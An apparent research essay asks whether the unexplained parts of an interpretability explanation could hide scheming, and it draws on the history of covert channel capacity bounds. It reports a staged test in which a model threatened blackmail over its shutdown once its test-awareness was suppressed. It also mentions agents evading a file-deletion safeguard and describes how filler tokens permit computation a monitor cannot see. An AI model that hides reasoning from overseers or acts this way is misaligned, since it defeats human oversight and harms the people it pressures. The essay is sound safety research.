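# Bounding the capacity for hidden cognition in the unexplained parts of a model

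## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by describing what its parts do. Its methods explain only some of a network. The unexplained part is a nuisance for most scientific purposes, but it is a more serious problem for someone checking whether an AI system is safe, because a system working towards a goal that nobody gave it might do the relevant computing there. Computer-security evaluators once faced a similar worry about secret communication, and they addressed it with limits in bits per second. It is not obvious that anyone can set similar limits on the computation in the unexplained part of a network.

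In a recent audit, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool. One language model takes the list of numbers inside Opus 4.6 at a single point in its processing and writes a few paragraphs of English about it. A second model tries to rebuild the numbers from those paragraphs alone. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the more information about the original the paragraphs must contain. The tools in the paper scored between 60% and 80% on the usual measure of closeness.

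Suppose an auditor can read a description of 70% of what a layer holds and finds nothing alarming in it. Is the other 30% large enough to hold a plan?

### Networks and their explanations

A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from an input using those weights, and they change with every word. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a long vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and every layer reads it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model uses this vector to predict the next token.

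A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a line of code having a bug. The network often represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and according to the same review, the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

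A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector $x$, assigns strengths $z$ to the entries of a large dictionary of candidate features, nearly all of them zero, and adds up the active entries to form a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In one common version, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first part penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary. What the reconstruction misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the error term. Dividing its variance by the variance of the activations gives the fraction of variance unexplained,

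$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation. The auditor's 30% is this number.

Here, explaining a component means replacing it with a simpler description and checking whether the model performs worse. For example, a researcher may suspect that a component copies names from earlier in the text. She writes that rule as a short program and runs the model with the program in place of the component. If the model predicts text as well as before, the rule explains the component, at least on that text. If it predicts worse, the drop in performance measures what the rule missed. The usual score is loss recovered, the share of predictive performance that the replacement preserves, measured against a crude baseline such as fixing the component's output at its average. Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder the same way, by replacing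 $x$ with $\hat{x}$.

The unexplained part of a network is whatever an explanation leaves unaccounted for in its activations, weights or performance. Some methods add this remainder back as an error term, so that the model behaves exactly as it did before. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this term then contains "everything else".

In the comments on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, an online forum post, one reader proposed, roughly, that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where a deceptive mechanism might sit. A reply objected that reconstructions from sparse autoencoders might still contain a good deal that researchers do not understand, either in the exact strengths of features or in features that do not quite mean what researchers think. The same objection applies to descriptions in English. Fraser-Taliente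 and colleagues note that their training objective rewards accurate reconstruction but does not require the text to be readable or even relevant, so they rely on a suitable starting point and an added penalty to keep it readable and relevant. The error term is therefore a lower bound on what an auditor has failed to understand, because some of that may sit inside the explanation.

### Hidden cognition and scheming

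Hidden cognition is goal-directed computation in a network that the available explanation does not describe. Because the definition depends on the explanation, a better method can make hidden cognition no longer hidden without changing the model. Much of it is presumably harmless. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that when Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it already represents the rhyme "rabbit" at the line break, before writing any of the second line. They edited the English description of the activation to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. About half the time, the second line changed accordingly. This is a small plan that the model's output did not reveal beforehand.

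Scheming is a narrower term for a model pursuing its own goals while acting cooperative to avoid correction. Published versions of this definition vary. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from real use, equates scheming with covert misalignment, where misalignment means that a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. Its incidents include coding agents that got around a safeguard against deleting files. The annotation guide in *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, is stricter and requires both deliberate concealment and a long-term goal of self-protection or power.

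The choice matters when setting a limit on unseen computation. Pursuing power over weeks probably takes memory and a fair amount of planning, so a tight enough limit might rule it out. Dodging one safeguard may take very little of either. Some scheming also doesn't depend on hidden cognition, because a model can write out its scheme in its chain of thought, the text it produces as it reasons before answering.

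### Why a share explained is not a limit

The auditor's 70% is an average over many activations, so it constrains rare events only weakly. If a million tokens have equal variance and an explanation is perfect on all but one, where it captures nothing, it scores 99.9999%. It would get the same score even if the computation at that one token determined whether the model reports a fault.

By Markov's inequality, if the mean squared error is $\varepsilon$, then at most one activation in $k$ can have a squared error of $k\varepsilon$ or more. But this bound holds only for the distribution that the researchers sampled, and the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. The average also runs over directions, so one dominant direction can make the score high even if the others are reconstructed poorly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a case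 in which 99.96% of the variance was explained but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction was missing.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the best evidence that a part of the activations can account for little of their variance and still matter greatly to what the model can do. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers find the direction in the residual stream that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. What they call the J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance of activations. Yet when the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position, across a wide band of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy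 on two-step reasoning fell to near zero. (A typical question asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, which requires "spider" as an unspoken middle step.) Accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly fell.

A second experiment split the model's representation of a concept into its J-space component, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it, and tried to swap in a different item by editing one component or the other, with edits of equal magnitude. Editing the J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for editing the rest.

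People can read the J-space, so this result does not reveal a plan hidden in the remainder. It does weaken the inference that a small part of a model is unimportant. It equally weakens the inference that a large part is dangerous, because most of the variance did little for this task. Participants in a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, had already argued over how much of a model's ability an explanation can miss while scoring well. For an auditor, this means that 30% unexplained could be harmless and 0.04% could be enough for hidden cognition.

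### Information, computation and consequence

Part of the difficulty is that "how much could be in there" can mean three things. The first is information, measured in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question, and picking out one of $N$ possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits. The second is computation, measured by either the number of operations or the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the previous step's result. The third is consequence, meaning the harm that follows.

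Experiments with filler tokens separate information from computation fairly cleanly. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer questions without writing out any reasoning. In some runs, they put a row of dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer. The dots carry no information about the reasoning, since the experimenters wrote them beforehand. Even so, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) had found a smaller gain for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics, from 45% to 51%, when the prompt counted to 300 before the answer, and 300 words of lorem ipsum worked equally well.

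The dots give the model room to compute. It runs all its layers at every dot and can use the results at later positions. A monitor could therefore prove that the visible text leaks zero bits about the reasoning without limiting the reasoning at all. The model's activations did contain information about the reasoning, and Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values from the activations at the filler positions 82–94% of the time.

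The same experiments show that the term "computation" must be used carefully. A row of dots adds operations but does not lengthen the longest chain of steps, because every path from the question to the answer still crosses the same number of layers. The readouts are consistent with this, since the intermediate values looked more like the model's usual single pass, spread over extra positions, than like a derivation written out line by line.

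Neither of the other two determines consequence. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The model never resorted to blackmail, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" from early on. When the researchers switched off the patterns related to being in a test, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Whether a situation is real or staged is only one bit of information, yet the behaviour that the test was meant to rule out depended partly on it.

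A limit on information, then, does not establish a limit on computation or harm without a further argument. The question for each of the eight cases that follow is whether it limits information, computation or harm.

### Measurements, upper bounds and probabilities

Statements about the unexplained part also differ in kind, and the kinds are easy to confuse. A measurement shows what the part does on the inputs tested. Loss recovered and the collapse of two-step reasoning without the J-space are both measurements.

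An upper bound is a claim about what the part could do on every input in a stated class, including inputs an adversary picks. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the opaque serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation steps that does not pass through a point people can read, such as a written token. The bounds hold whether or not the models ever use that much depth, for good purposes or bad.

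Neither a measurement nor a bound gives the probability that the part does something bad, because that probability depends on what training tends to produce. For example, in the reply about smuggling, a commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* puts the chance that a superintelligent system could smuggle unwanted things past people's understanding at more than 0.1%. This estimate is a considered guess, with no calculation behind it.

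The three are loosely connected. The unexplained part can do whatever it does in a test, so a valid upper bound on its capacity must be at least as high as the capacity measured. If the bound is below the minimum capacity a harmful plan requires, the probability of such a plan is zero. Otherwise, the bound is compatible with almost any probability, so it is of little use to an auditor without some estimate of that minimum.

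### The analogy with covert channels

The hope that a useful ceiling exists comes largely from computer security. The *covert channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an unintended or unauthorised channel inside a system that lets two cooperating entities pass information in violation of the system's security policy, without exceeding their access rights. Evaluators could estimate the capacity of such a channel, the highest rate at which it carries information reliably, without knowing what a spy would want to send. The error term in a neural network passes from one layer to the next, and researchers might similarly hope to bound how much information it can carry without first working out what it means.

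The definition of a covert channel is hard to apply to the inside of a network. It requires a sender, a receiver and a policy, all known to the evaluator before measurement starts, and a network comes with none of these specified. An analyst can call the early layers the sender and the late layers the receiver, but one training process shaped both, and the network works by passing information between them. The policy is even harder to specify. A rule against all undescribed communication would forbid the plan to rhyme with "rabbit" as well as any plan to deceive, and a rule against only plans to deceive would require someone to be able to tell the two kinds apart.

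## How security evaluators measured covert channels

Covert channels entered computer security through Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. An operating system can stop the program from opening files it has no right to open, but the program has to see the customer's data to do its job, and it may pass what it sees to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

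One of Lampson's examples is the bill, which a program can use to leak data because the program's owner has to get a copy. If the last two digits of the price are free to vary, they can carry up to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits about the customer. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To reduce it to zero, the customer has to work out the bill from the owner's price list, and the owner can only accept or refuse the job.

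Other paths are harder to spot. Two programs that run at the same time share a processor and a disk, so one can signal by alternating between heavy and light use while the other measures how quickly the machine responds. Activity from other programs adds noise, but as long as the sender has some effect on the machine's speed, error-correcting codes can still get a message through reliably, if slowly.

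To confine a program completely, the operating system would have to block every such path, and Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking the ones he could identify might also take a lot of resources. He suggested, in a single sentence, a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to bound the capacity of the covert channels. Evaluators spent much of the next two decades working out how to do that.

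### What the US criteria required

The US Department of Defense made bounding the capacity of covert channels an official practice. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book, appeared in August 1983 and, with a few changes, became a department standard in December 1985. Evaluators used the criteria to grade systems in classes from D (lowest) to A1 (highest).

The main worry was a Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden function. Loepere (1984), in *Covert Channel Analysis*, explained the danger to fellow developers of the Multics operating system. Someone with a low clearance writes the program, and someone with a high clearance runs it. The program then reads classified files and signals their contents to a second program, which its author is running at the same time. Ordinary access controls do not stop this, because the Trojan horse is allowed to read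 the files and never writes to anything that its author is allowed to read.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the criteria, defines two kinds of covert channel. In a storage channel, one process (a running program) writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of the system so that another detects a change in response time. The requirements on covert channels began at class B2, the third from the top, where a developer had to search thoroughly for storage channels and determine the maximum rate of each one found, by measurement or by engineering estimate. At B3 the search extended to timing channels. At A1 the developer had to use formal methods and justify every channel that remained.

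*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (NCSC-TG-030; National Computer Security Center, 1993) explains how developers could meet these requirements. Virgil Gligor was its main author. The developer first finds the channels and estimates the maximum rate at which each could transmit information, then removes, slows or monitors each one, and finally tests whether the remedy works.

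### Finding the channels

A system can obey all its access rules and still have covert channels. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalled learning this at MITRE. He had just proved that an experimental kernel, the core of an operating system, satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a standard set of rules about who may read and write which data. The kernel's designer then explained that a high-level process could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof could still be correct, because the model's rules governed access to files but not the amount of disk space left.

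The Multics developers searched for covert channels by brainstorming. As Loepere describes it, several people who know the system's internals sit in a closed room and propose ways to abuse each mechanism, while the others bluntly criticize their ideas. The group then investigates the resulting list. By 1993, Gligor could describe more systematic methods, three of which are relevant here.

The oldest method is information-flow analysis. The analyst works out where each statement in a program or its specification moves information. Copying $b$ into $a$ moves information from $b$ to $a$. Setting $w$ to one of two values depending on $v$ also moves information from $v$ to $w$, since anyone who sees $w$ may learn something about $v$. The analyst then tries to prove that every flow goes to a variable at least as highly classified as its source. Any flow for which the proof fails is a possible covert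 channel. The method usually flags too many flows, because a kernel's internal variables often have no fixed classification. When analysts applied it to SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, the proof failed for 68 flows, and only 14 of them caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and 116 of those were false alarms.

Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is easier to apply. It is a table with a row for each operation a user can request and a column for each variable those operations touch. The analyst marks whether each operation reads or modifies each variable, adds the indirect reads, and looks for columns that contain both marks. The variable in such a column is a possible channel if a highly cleared process can modify it and a less cleared one can read it. An analyst can build the matrix from a reference manual alone, but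 it will then be only as complete as the manual. Gligor compared a matrix built from the manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix for the same three variables. The matrix lacked about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

Noninterference analysis, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, starts from the opposite end. It asks whether one user's actions can make any difference to what another user sees. Let $w$ be a sequence of inputs from all users, ending with a request from user $Y$. Let $Y(w)$ be the answer that $Y$ gets, and let $w/X$ be the same sequence with all of user $X$'s inputs deleted. Then $X$ does not interfere with $Y$ if, for every such sequence,

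$$Y(w) = Y(w/X).$$

In 1987, Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* connected this condition to information theory. If $X$ does not interfere with $Y$, and $X$'s inputs are statistically independent of everyone else's, then no information flows from $X$ to $Y$. This result is much stronger than a list of channels because it rules out channels nobody has thought of. However, it holds only for the system as specified, and Gligor reported that no available tool could handle a system of significant size. Kernels were also poor candidates because they have many shared variables and their users usually interfere with each other a little.

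Even a careful search of a specification could miss channels in the finished system. The SCOMP analysts found that much of the code, including code for debugging and performance monitoring, had no counterpart in the formal specification. Searching the source code instead was slow. One method that avoided most false alarms took two programmer-years on Secure Xenix.

### Estimating the fastest rate

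Once the developer has a list, each channel on it needs a number. Gligor's advice was to work out how fast the channel could run under ideal conditions for the spy, which meant making three assumptions:

- The channel has no noise.
- No processes other than the sender and the receiver are running.
- The sender and the receiver can synchronise at no cost.

These assumptions are unrealistic. Other processes, for example, could cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%. But an evaluator cannot count on the machine being busy, since a spy can wait until it is quiet. Nor can an evaluator predict how the two programs will synchronise, because their method is private. Typically ten to forty operations could work a channel, and Gligor also recommended timing the fastest of them. He recommended measuring how long the machine takes to switch between processes perhaps a hundred thousand times and using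 the lowest value.

Millen's 1987 paper has a small example that shows why other users matter so much. Imagine a machine with a single switch that every user can flip and every user can see. User $X$ signals to user $Y$ by flipping it or leaving it alone. What $Y$ sees depends on whether the total number of flips since the last look is odd or even. If $q$ is the probability that everyone except $X$ makes an even number of flips, the capacity of the channel is

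$$C = 1 - H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

in bits per look. If $Y$ knows what the others did, $X$ can send one full bit each time. If the others are as unpredictable as a coin toss, $q$ is 0.5 and the capacity is zero. The machine is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who wants a figure that holds whatever the other users do has to choose one bit.

For a channel on the list, the estimate was, or was at least meant to be, a true upper bound in the sense of the previous section. It applied to a particular machine, because processor speed, disk speed and memory size all affected the timings. The developer had to record these three details so that an independent evaluator could repeat the measurements.

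### A channel worked through

The guide applies a method of Millen's to a channel in Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2 personal computer. The kernel keeps track of the files in use in an inode table, which has a limited number of slots. When the table is full, opening another file fails. A highly cleared process can therefore send a bit by filling the last slot or leaving it free. The receiver tries to open a file and records a 1 if the attempt fails and a 0 if it succeeds.

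Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds whether or not the attempt succeeds, and closing one takes 0.2. For every bit, control also has to pass from the sender to the receiver and back, at 3 milliseconds each way. How long a bit takes depends on the state of the table beforehand:

| Table before | Bit sent | What the two processes do | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | The receiver fails to open a file | 18 ms |
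| Full | 0 | The sender closes a file; the receiver opens one and closes it again | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | The receiver opens a file and closes it again | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | The sender opens a file; the receiver fails to open one | 30 ms |

Millen's method counts how many different messages fit into a given time. Let $N_0(t)$ be the number of messages that take exactly $t$ milliseconds starting with a full table, and $N_1(t)$ the number starting with a table that is not full. A message that starts with a full table begins either with a 1, which takes 18 ms and leaves the table full, or with a 0, which takes 18.4 ms and leaves a place free. The same reasoning applies to the other starting state, so

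$$N_0(t) = N_0(t-18) + N_1(t-18.4),$$
$$N_1(t) = N_1(t-18.2) + N_0(t-30).$$

Over long times, both counts grow exponentially, as $A_0x^t$ and $A_1x^t$ for some growth factor $x$. Substituting these into the two equations and eliminating $A_0$ and $A_1$ leaves one equation for $x$:

$$(1-x^{-18})(1-x^{-18.2}) = x^{-48.4}.$$

Its largest solution is $x \approx 1.03356$. Each extra millisecond therefore multiplies the number of possible messages by about 1.03356, which adds $\log_2 x \approx 0.04763$ bits. The channel's capacity is 47.63 bits per second.

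Gligor also gives a simpler formula, from earlier work with C.-R. Tsai, which assumes that the four transitions are equally common. The average transition then takes 21.15 ms and sends one bit, which gives 47.28 bits per second. Millen's figure is slightly higher because the best possible code uses the slow 30 ms transition for about 22.5% of bits rather than 25%.

Here the difference hardly matters, and Gligor reports that the two methods stay within 20% of each other when a 0 and a 1 take similar times. They can give very different results once someone tries to fix the channel. Suppose the developers add a one-second delay to every failed attempt to open a file. Every 1 now takes over a second, while a 0 still takes about 18 ms. The simpler formula gives 1.9 bits per second. Millen's method gives 4.2, because it allows for a sender who switches to a code in which only about one symbol in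 twenty is a 1 and the positions of the 1s carry most of the information. An evaluator who assumed that the sender would keep using the old code would underestimate the remaining capacity by more than a factor of two.

### Thresholds and remedies

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* treats a rate above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. According to Millen's retrospective, the terminals were ASR-33 teletypes. The guideline rates channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also calls for systems to be able to audit, wherever possible, the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

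The guideline tolerated some leaks because many slow channels come from basic features of a system's design, and slowing them further often slows the machine for everyone. The thresholds thus reflect the speed of a teletype and the performance lost by fixing channels. They don't account for how much harm a given leak would do. Gligor conceded that no specific policy justified the numbers. Moskowitz and Kang went further in *Covert Channels*, arguing that an analysis of capacity alone is not enough.

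The Multics developers used the thresholds to decide how to handle each channel. They had to remove any channel above 100 bits per second or slow it into a lower band. If a channel was between 10 and 100, they could instead have the system detect and log attempts to use it. If it was between 1 and 10, they only had to mention it in the security administrator's manual, and they could ignore any channel below 1. Under these rules, the system would at least have to detect and log attempts to use a channel like the inode table's, at 47.63 bits per second.

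Developers usually remove a channel by stopping the two processes from sharing whatever carries the signal. For example, if each process has a fixed allowance of disk space, and the allowances add up to no more than the disk holds, no process can detect whether another has used up its allowance. However, space sits idle when a process does not need its full allowance. Some shared resources, such as the connection between a processor and its memory, cannot be divided this way, but processes with different clearances can take turns using them.

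Slowing a covert channel can have little effect on a system's performance. Unix systems numbered new processes consecutively, so a receiver could read a signal by creating two processes and checking for a gap between their numbers. This channel carried 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random reduced the rate to almost nothing, with negligible overhead. Delaying error messages also has little effect on performance, because programs seldom run into a full table unless someone is using it to signal. A technique called fuzzy time blurred the clocks that programs could see, and reduced performance by 5–6% on a VAX computer. Millen recalled an even simpler remedy, an adjustable setting that lengthened every request to the operating system by a given number of milliseconds. An administrator could use it to make the covert channels as slow as desired, but it slowed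 everything else too.

Auditing works only if the signal looks unusual. Loepere pointed out that a user who repeatedly asks for space on a full disk stands out in a log. But programs constantly fetch pages of memory from disk, so a log of those events would be enormous and useless for identifying who was signalling. Even with a good log, an auditor cannot tell what leaked if the sender encrypted it first. The criteria required only that a system be able to audit covert channels, so an administrator could leave auditing switched off.

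Testing came last. The original rate could be an engineering estimate, but the developer had to measure the rate that remained after the remedy.

### What the accounting left out

The most serious gap, Lampson's, was that the criteria required a rate only for each identified channel, so any channel that nobody had identified was left out. A developer who searched badly would report fewer channels and appear to have a safer system. Gligor insisted on methods that an evaluator could repeat, partly to guard against this, but an evaluator who repeats a method that overlooks some channels will overlook them too.

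Another gap was aggregation, the use of several channels at once. The criteria set limits for each channel separately and neither required nor recommended adding them up. Ten channels at 0.9 bits per second would each be acceptable, although together they might carry as much as 9 bits per second. Gligor thought developers should consider aggregation anyway, and suggested a rough estimate that sets the time for switching between processes to zero and sums the rates of any channels that run in parallel. The first step alone raises the inode table channel from 47 to 66 bits per second by the simpler formula.

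The combined capacity of several covert channels depends on how they are connected. Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, examined a Xenix file-creation operation that checks three shared resources in a fixed order and stops at the first error. The receiver can therefore see four outcomes, one for each error and one for success, which gives two bits per attempt. Three independent channels would have given three bits. In general, $N$ resources checked in sequence yield $\log_2(N+1)$ bits per attempt, so the total grows much more slowly than the number of channels. Adding the channels' individual rates is safe, but it can considerably overstate the threat.

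Shieh also found channels that do not fit Millen's method as the guide presents it. The method needs a small number of states, such as full and not full. In the process-number channel, the sender can create zero, one, or fifty processes, and the receiver reads the size of the gap in process numbers. The sender can therefore send several bits in one exchange, but this makes the exchange longer, because sending $n$ bits may take up to $2^n - 1$ new processes. The evaluator has to find the number of bits per exchange that gives the best rate.

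Transient channels pass a fixed amount of data and then disappear, so they have no long-run rate. A limit in bits per second therefore does not apply to them, even if one releases a large file in a single burst. Gligor advised analysing such a channel if it could leak a lot of data, but the thresholds did not specify how much was too much.

The bill was also missing. Lampson had classed it as a legitimate channel, because the customer and the owner both expect it to carry information, and had used "covert" only for paths that nobody intended for communication. Later writers widened the term to include storage channels but still excluded legitimate ones. Hiding a message inside permitted content became a separate subject, called information hiding. This exclusion matters for AI systems because their most obvious way to pass on information is in the answers people ask them for.

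### From lists of channels to measured hardware

Evaluators analysed covert channels for years without knowing whether anyone used them. To use one, a Trojan horse has to find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period to a partner running at the same time, without setting off an alarm. Millen wrote that the question stayed open because the subject was sensitive, until Bob Morris, a cryptographer who had worked for the US National Security Agency, gave the one-word answer "Yes" at a workshop.

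The international Common Criteria eventually replaced the US criteria, and bounding covert channels became a concern mainly for specialised products. One such product is the separation kernel, a small kernel whose main job is to keep programs apart, which must limit the rate of its timing channels to be certified (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014, *The Last Mile*). Meanwhile, the threat spread well beyond the military. *Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) lists cloud services, smartphones and web browsers among the systems at risk, because they all run code from strangers next to private data. Similar limits are now also useful for restricting how much data can leave the hardware that runs AI models.

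The best-documented modern case is seL4, a small kernel with an unusually complete set of mathematical proofs. Its developers have proved that it has no storage channels through any part of the machine's state that the kernel keeps track of. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) states that these proofs do not address timing. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind much of this work, this is because the specification does not include time. A proof about the specification therefore cannot reveal a channel that depends on how long something takes. The disk quota surprised Millen for the same reason, because his model did not include free disk space.

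Cock and colleagues measured the timing channels instead, over 2,000 hours of observation. One of these channels uses the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. The sender fills part of the cache, and the receiver counts how much of its own data it can read before its turn ends. The researchers repeated this for every possible input and built a table with 32,768 columns for the sender's inputs and 45,000 rows for the receiver's observations. Each entry is the probability of an observation given an input. They calculated the capacity from the table and multiplied it by the number of turns per second. On a recent ARM processor, the result was 2,400 bits per second, or 24 times the rate that the Orange Book called high.

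They then gave each program its own part of the main cache, a technique called cache colouring, and cleared the smaller caches whenever the processor switched programs. The channel still carried about 25 bits per second. Sampling error can make a closed channel look slightly open, but it could explain only about 15 bits per second in these data. They also found a previously undescribed channel that used the processor's count of executed instructions and carried 1,100 bits per second. The defences had worked better on processors from a few generations earlier.

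These figures differ from Millen's because his method assumed the best possible code over a channel whose timings the evaluator knew. A modern experiment measures one particular sender and receiver, and a better pair might communicate faster, so the result is not an upper bound. In *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020), Nils Wistoff and colleagues found channels through all five of the processor components that they tested. The one through the data cache carried 833 bits per second, enough to leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in just over a second. They call their encoding "rather primitive" and expect that a more sophisticated one could be significantly faster.

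In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that showed how much an inventory of covert channels could miss. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions will come next and execute them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work has already changed what is in the cache. An attacker can cause a wrong guess that touches secret data and then recover the data by timing the cache. Evaluators already knew that the cache could carry a signal, but their lists did not include senders made up of instructions whose results the processor had discarded. In Spectre, the sender can even be a program that was not written to leak data. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* concludes that an attacker can turn supposedly trustworthy code into a Trojan horse. An evaluator who had exempted trusted programs,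 as the 1993 guide sometimes allowed, would have missed such a sender.

Researchers have since focused much of their effort on closing timing channels without listing them first. When the processor switches between programs that must stay apart, it resets all the hidden state that the first program might have changed and makes the switch take a fixed time. In *fence.t.s* (2024), Wistoff, Heiser and Benini tested a processor instruction that does this and found that it closed every channel they tried. They stress that it is meant to work for any such state, including components they did not test. Trustworthy Systems reports that complete protection is not possible on ordinary processors because the hardware offers no way to reset everything. The group was still working on a proof for seL4 in 2026.

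This approach requires a list of everything that can hold a trace instead of a list of channels, and a chip maker may not publish all of that. Someone examining a neural network can read every activation that passes from one layer to the next, so their list is complete. But a network has no equivalent of the reset, because clearing the activations between layers would stop the network from working as well as blocking any hidden message.

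## Why a low leak rate does not guarantee low harm

Even if an evaluator found every covert channel in a system and slowed each one to half a bit per second, a secret of only a few bits could still leak within a minute. Security researchers raised this objection to their own measure in the 1990s, and it is more serious for a neural network than for the machines they were considering.

### A channel with zero capacity

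Capacity is a long-run average. It is the number of bits a channel can carry in a given time, divided by that time, in the limit as the time grows. Moskowitz and Kang, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, constructed a channel for which this average is useless. The channel has no noise and carries one bit per use, but each use takes twice as long as the one before. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2 and the third takes 4. Sending $n$ bits therefore takes $2^n - 1$ ticks, and the capacity is

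$$C = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0.$$

Although this channel has a capacity of zero, it delivers a four-bit message perfectly after 15 ticks. If a tick is a millisecond, ten bits take about a second, twenty take 17 minutes and forty take 35 years. Zero capacity is therefore a good measure of the risk to long files but a very misleading measure of the risk to a short secret. A second example, a transient channel that delivers 100 bits in the first tick and then only noise, also has a capacity of zero.

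Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a small message criterion, which defines tolerable leakage by a message's length in bits, how long it takes to arrive and how accurately it arrives. They did not set values for these because the right values depend on how sensitive the secret is.

Time and fidelity matter because a common remedy for a covert channel is to add noise. In one of their examples, a database keeps copies of a record for users with different clearances. A low-clearance user's request to change the record succeeds only if everyone votes yes, so a Trojan horse with a high clearance can send a 1 by voting no. It votes yes to send a 0, but somebody else may vote no, and the receiver can't tell who did. The designers can lower the channel's capacity by making everyone vote no at random more often. If fifteen users each vote no at random 35% of the time, an honest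 user needs 640 attempts on average to change a record.

That much noise reduces the capacity to about 0.002 bits per attempt. But a spy who wants a single bit can have the Trojan horse cast the same vote every time and wait for a success, which would prove that the bit is 0. If about 1,250 attempts all fail, the spy can assume the bit is 1, with a 1% chance of having missed a 0. The noise therefore delays honest users roughly half as much as it delays the spy.

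Moskowitz returned to the subject with LiWu Chang and Richard Newman in *Capacity Is the Wrong Paradigm* (2002), this time looking at messages hidden in images (steganography). They proposed judging a hiding method by its "capability", which includes how much it can carry, how easily someone can detect it and how well the message survives changes to the image. A long-run rate matters little if the sender has to stop early to avoid detection.

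### Measuring a leak by what an adversary can guess

The small message criterion describes what a system may leak, but it doesn't measure how much a given leak helps an adversary. Researchers in quantitative information flow took up that problem. Their usual setting is a program that takes a secret $X$ and produces an output $Y$ that the adversary sees. By 2009 most of them measured the leak with Claude Shannon's entropy, the average uncertainty about $X$ in bits:

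$$H(X) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}, \qquad \text{leakage} = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

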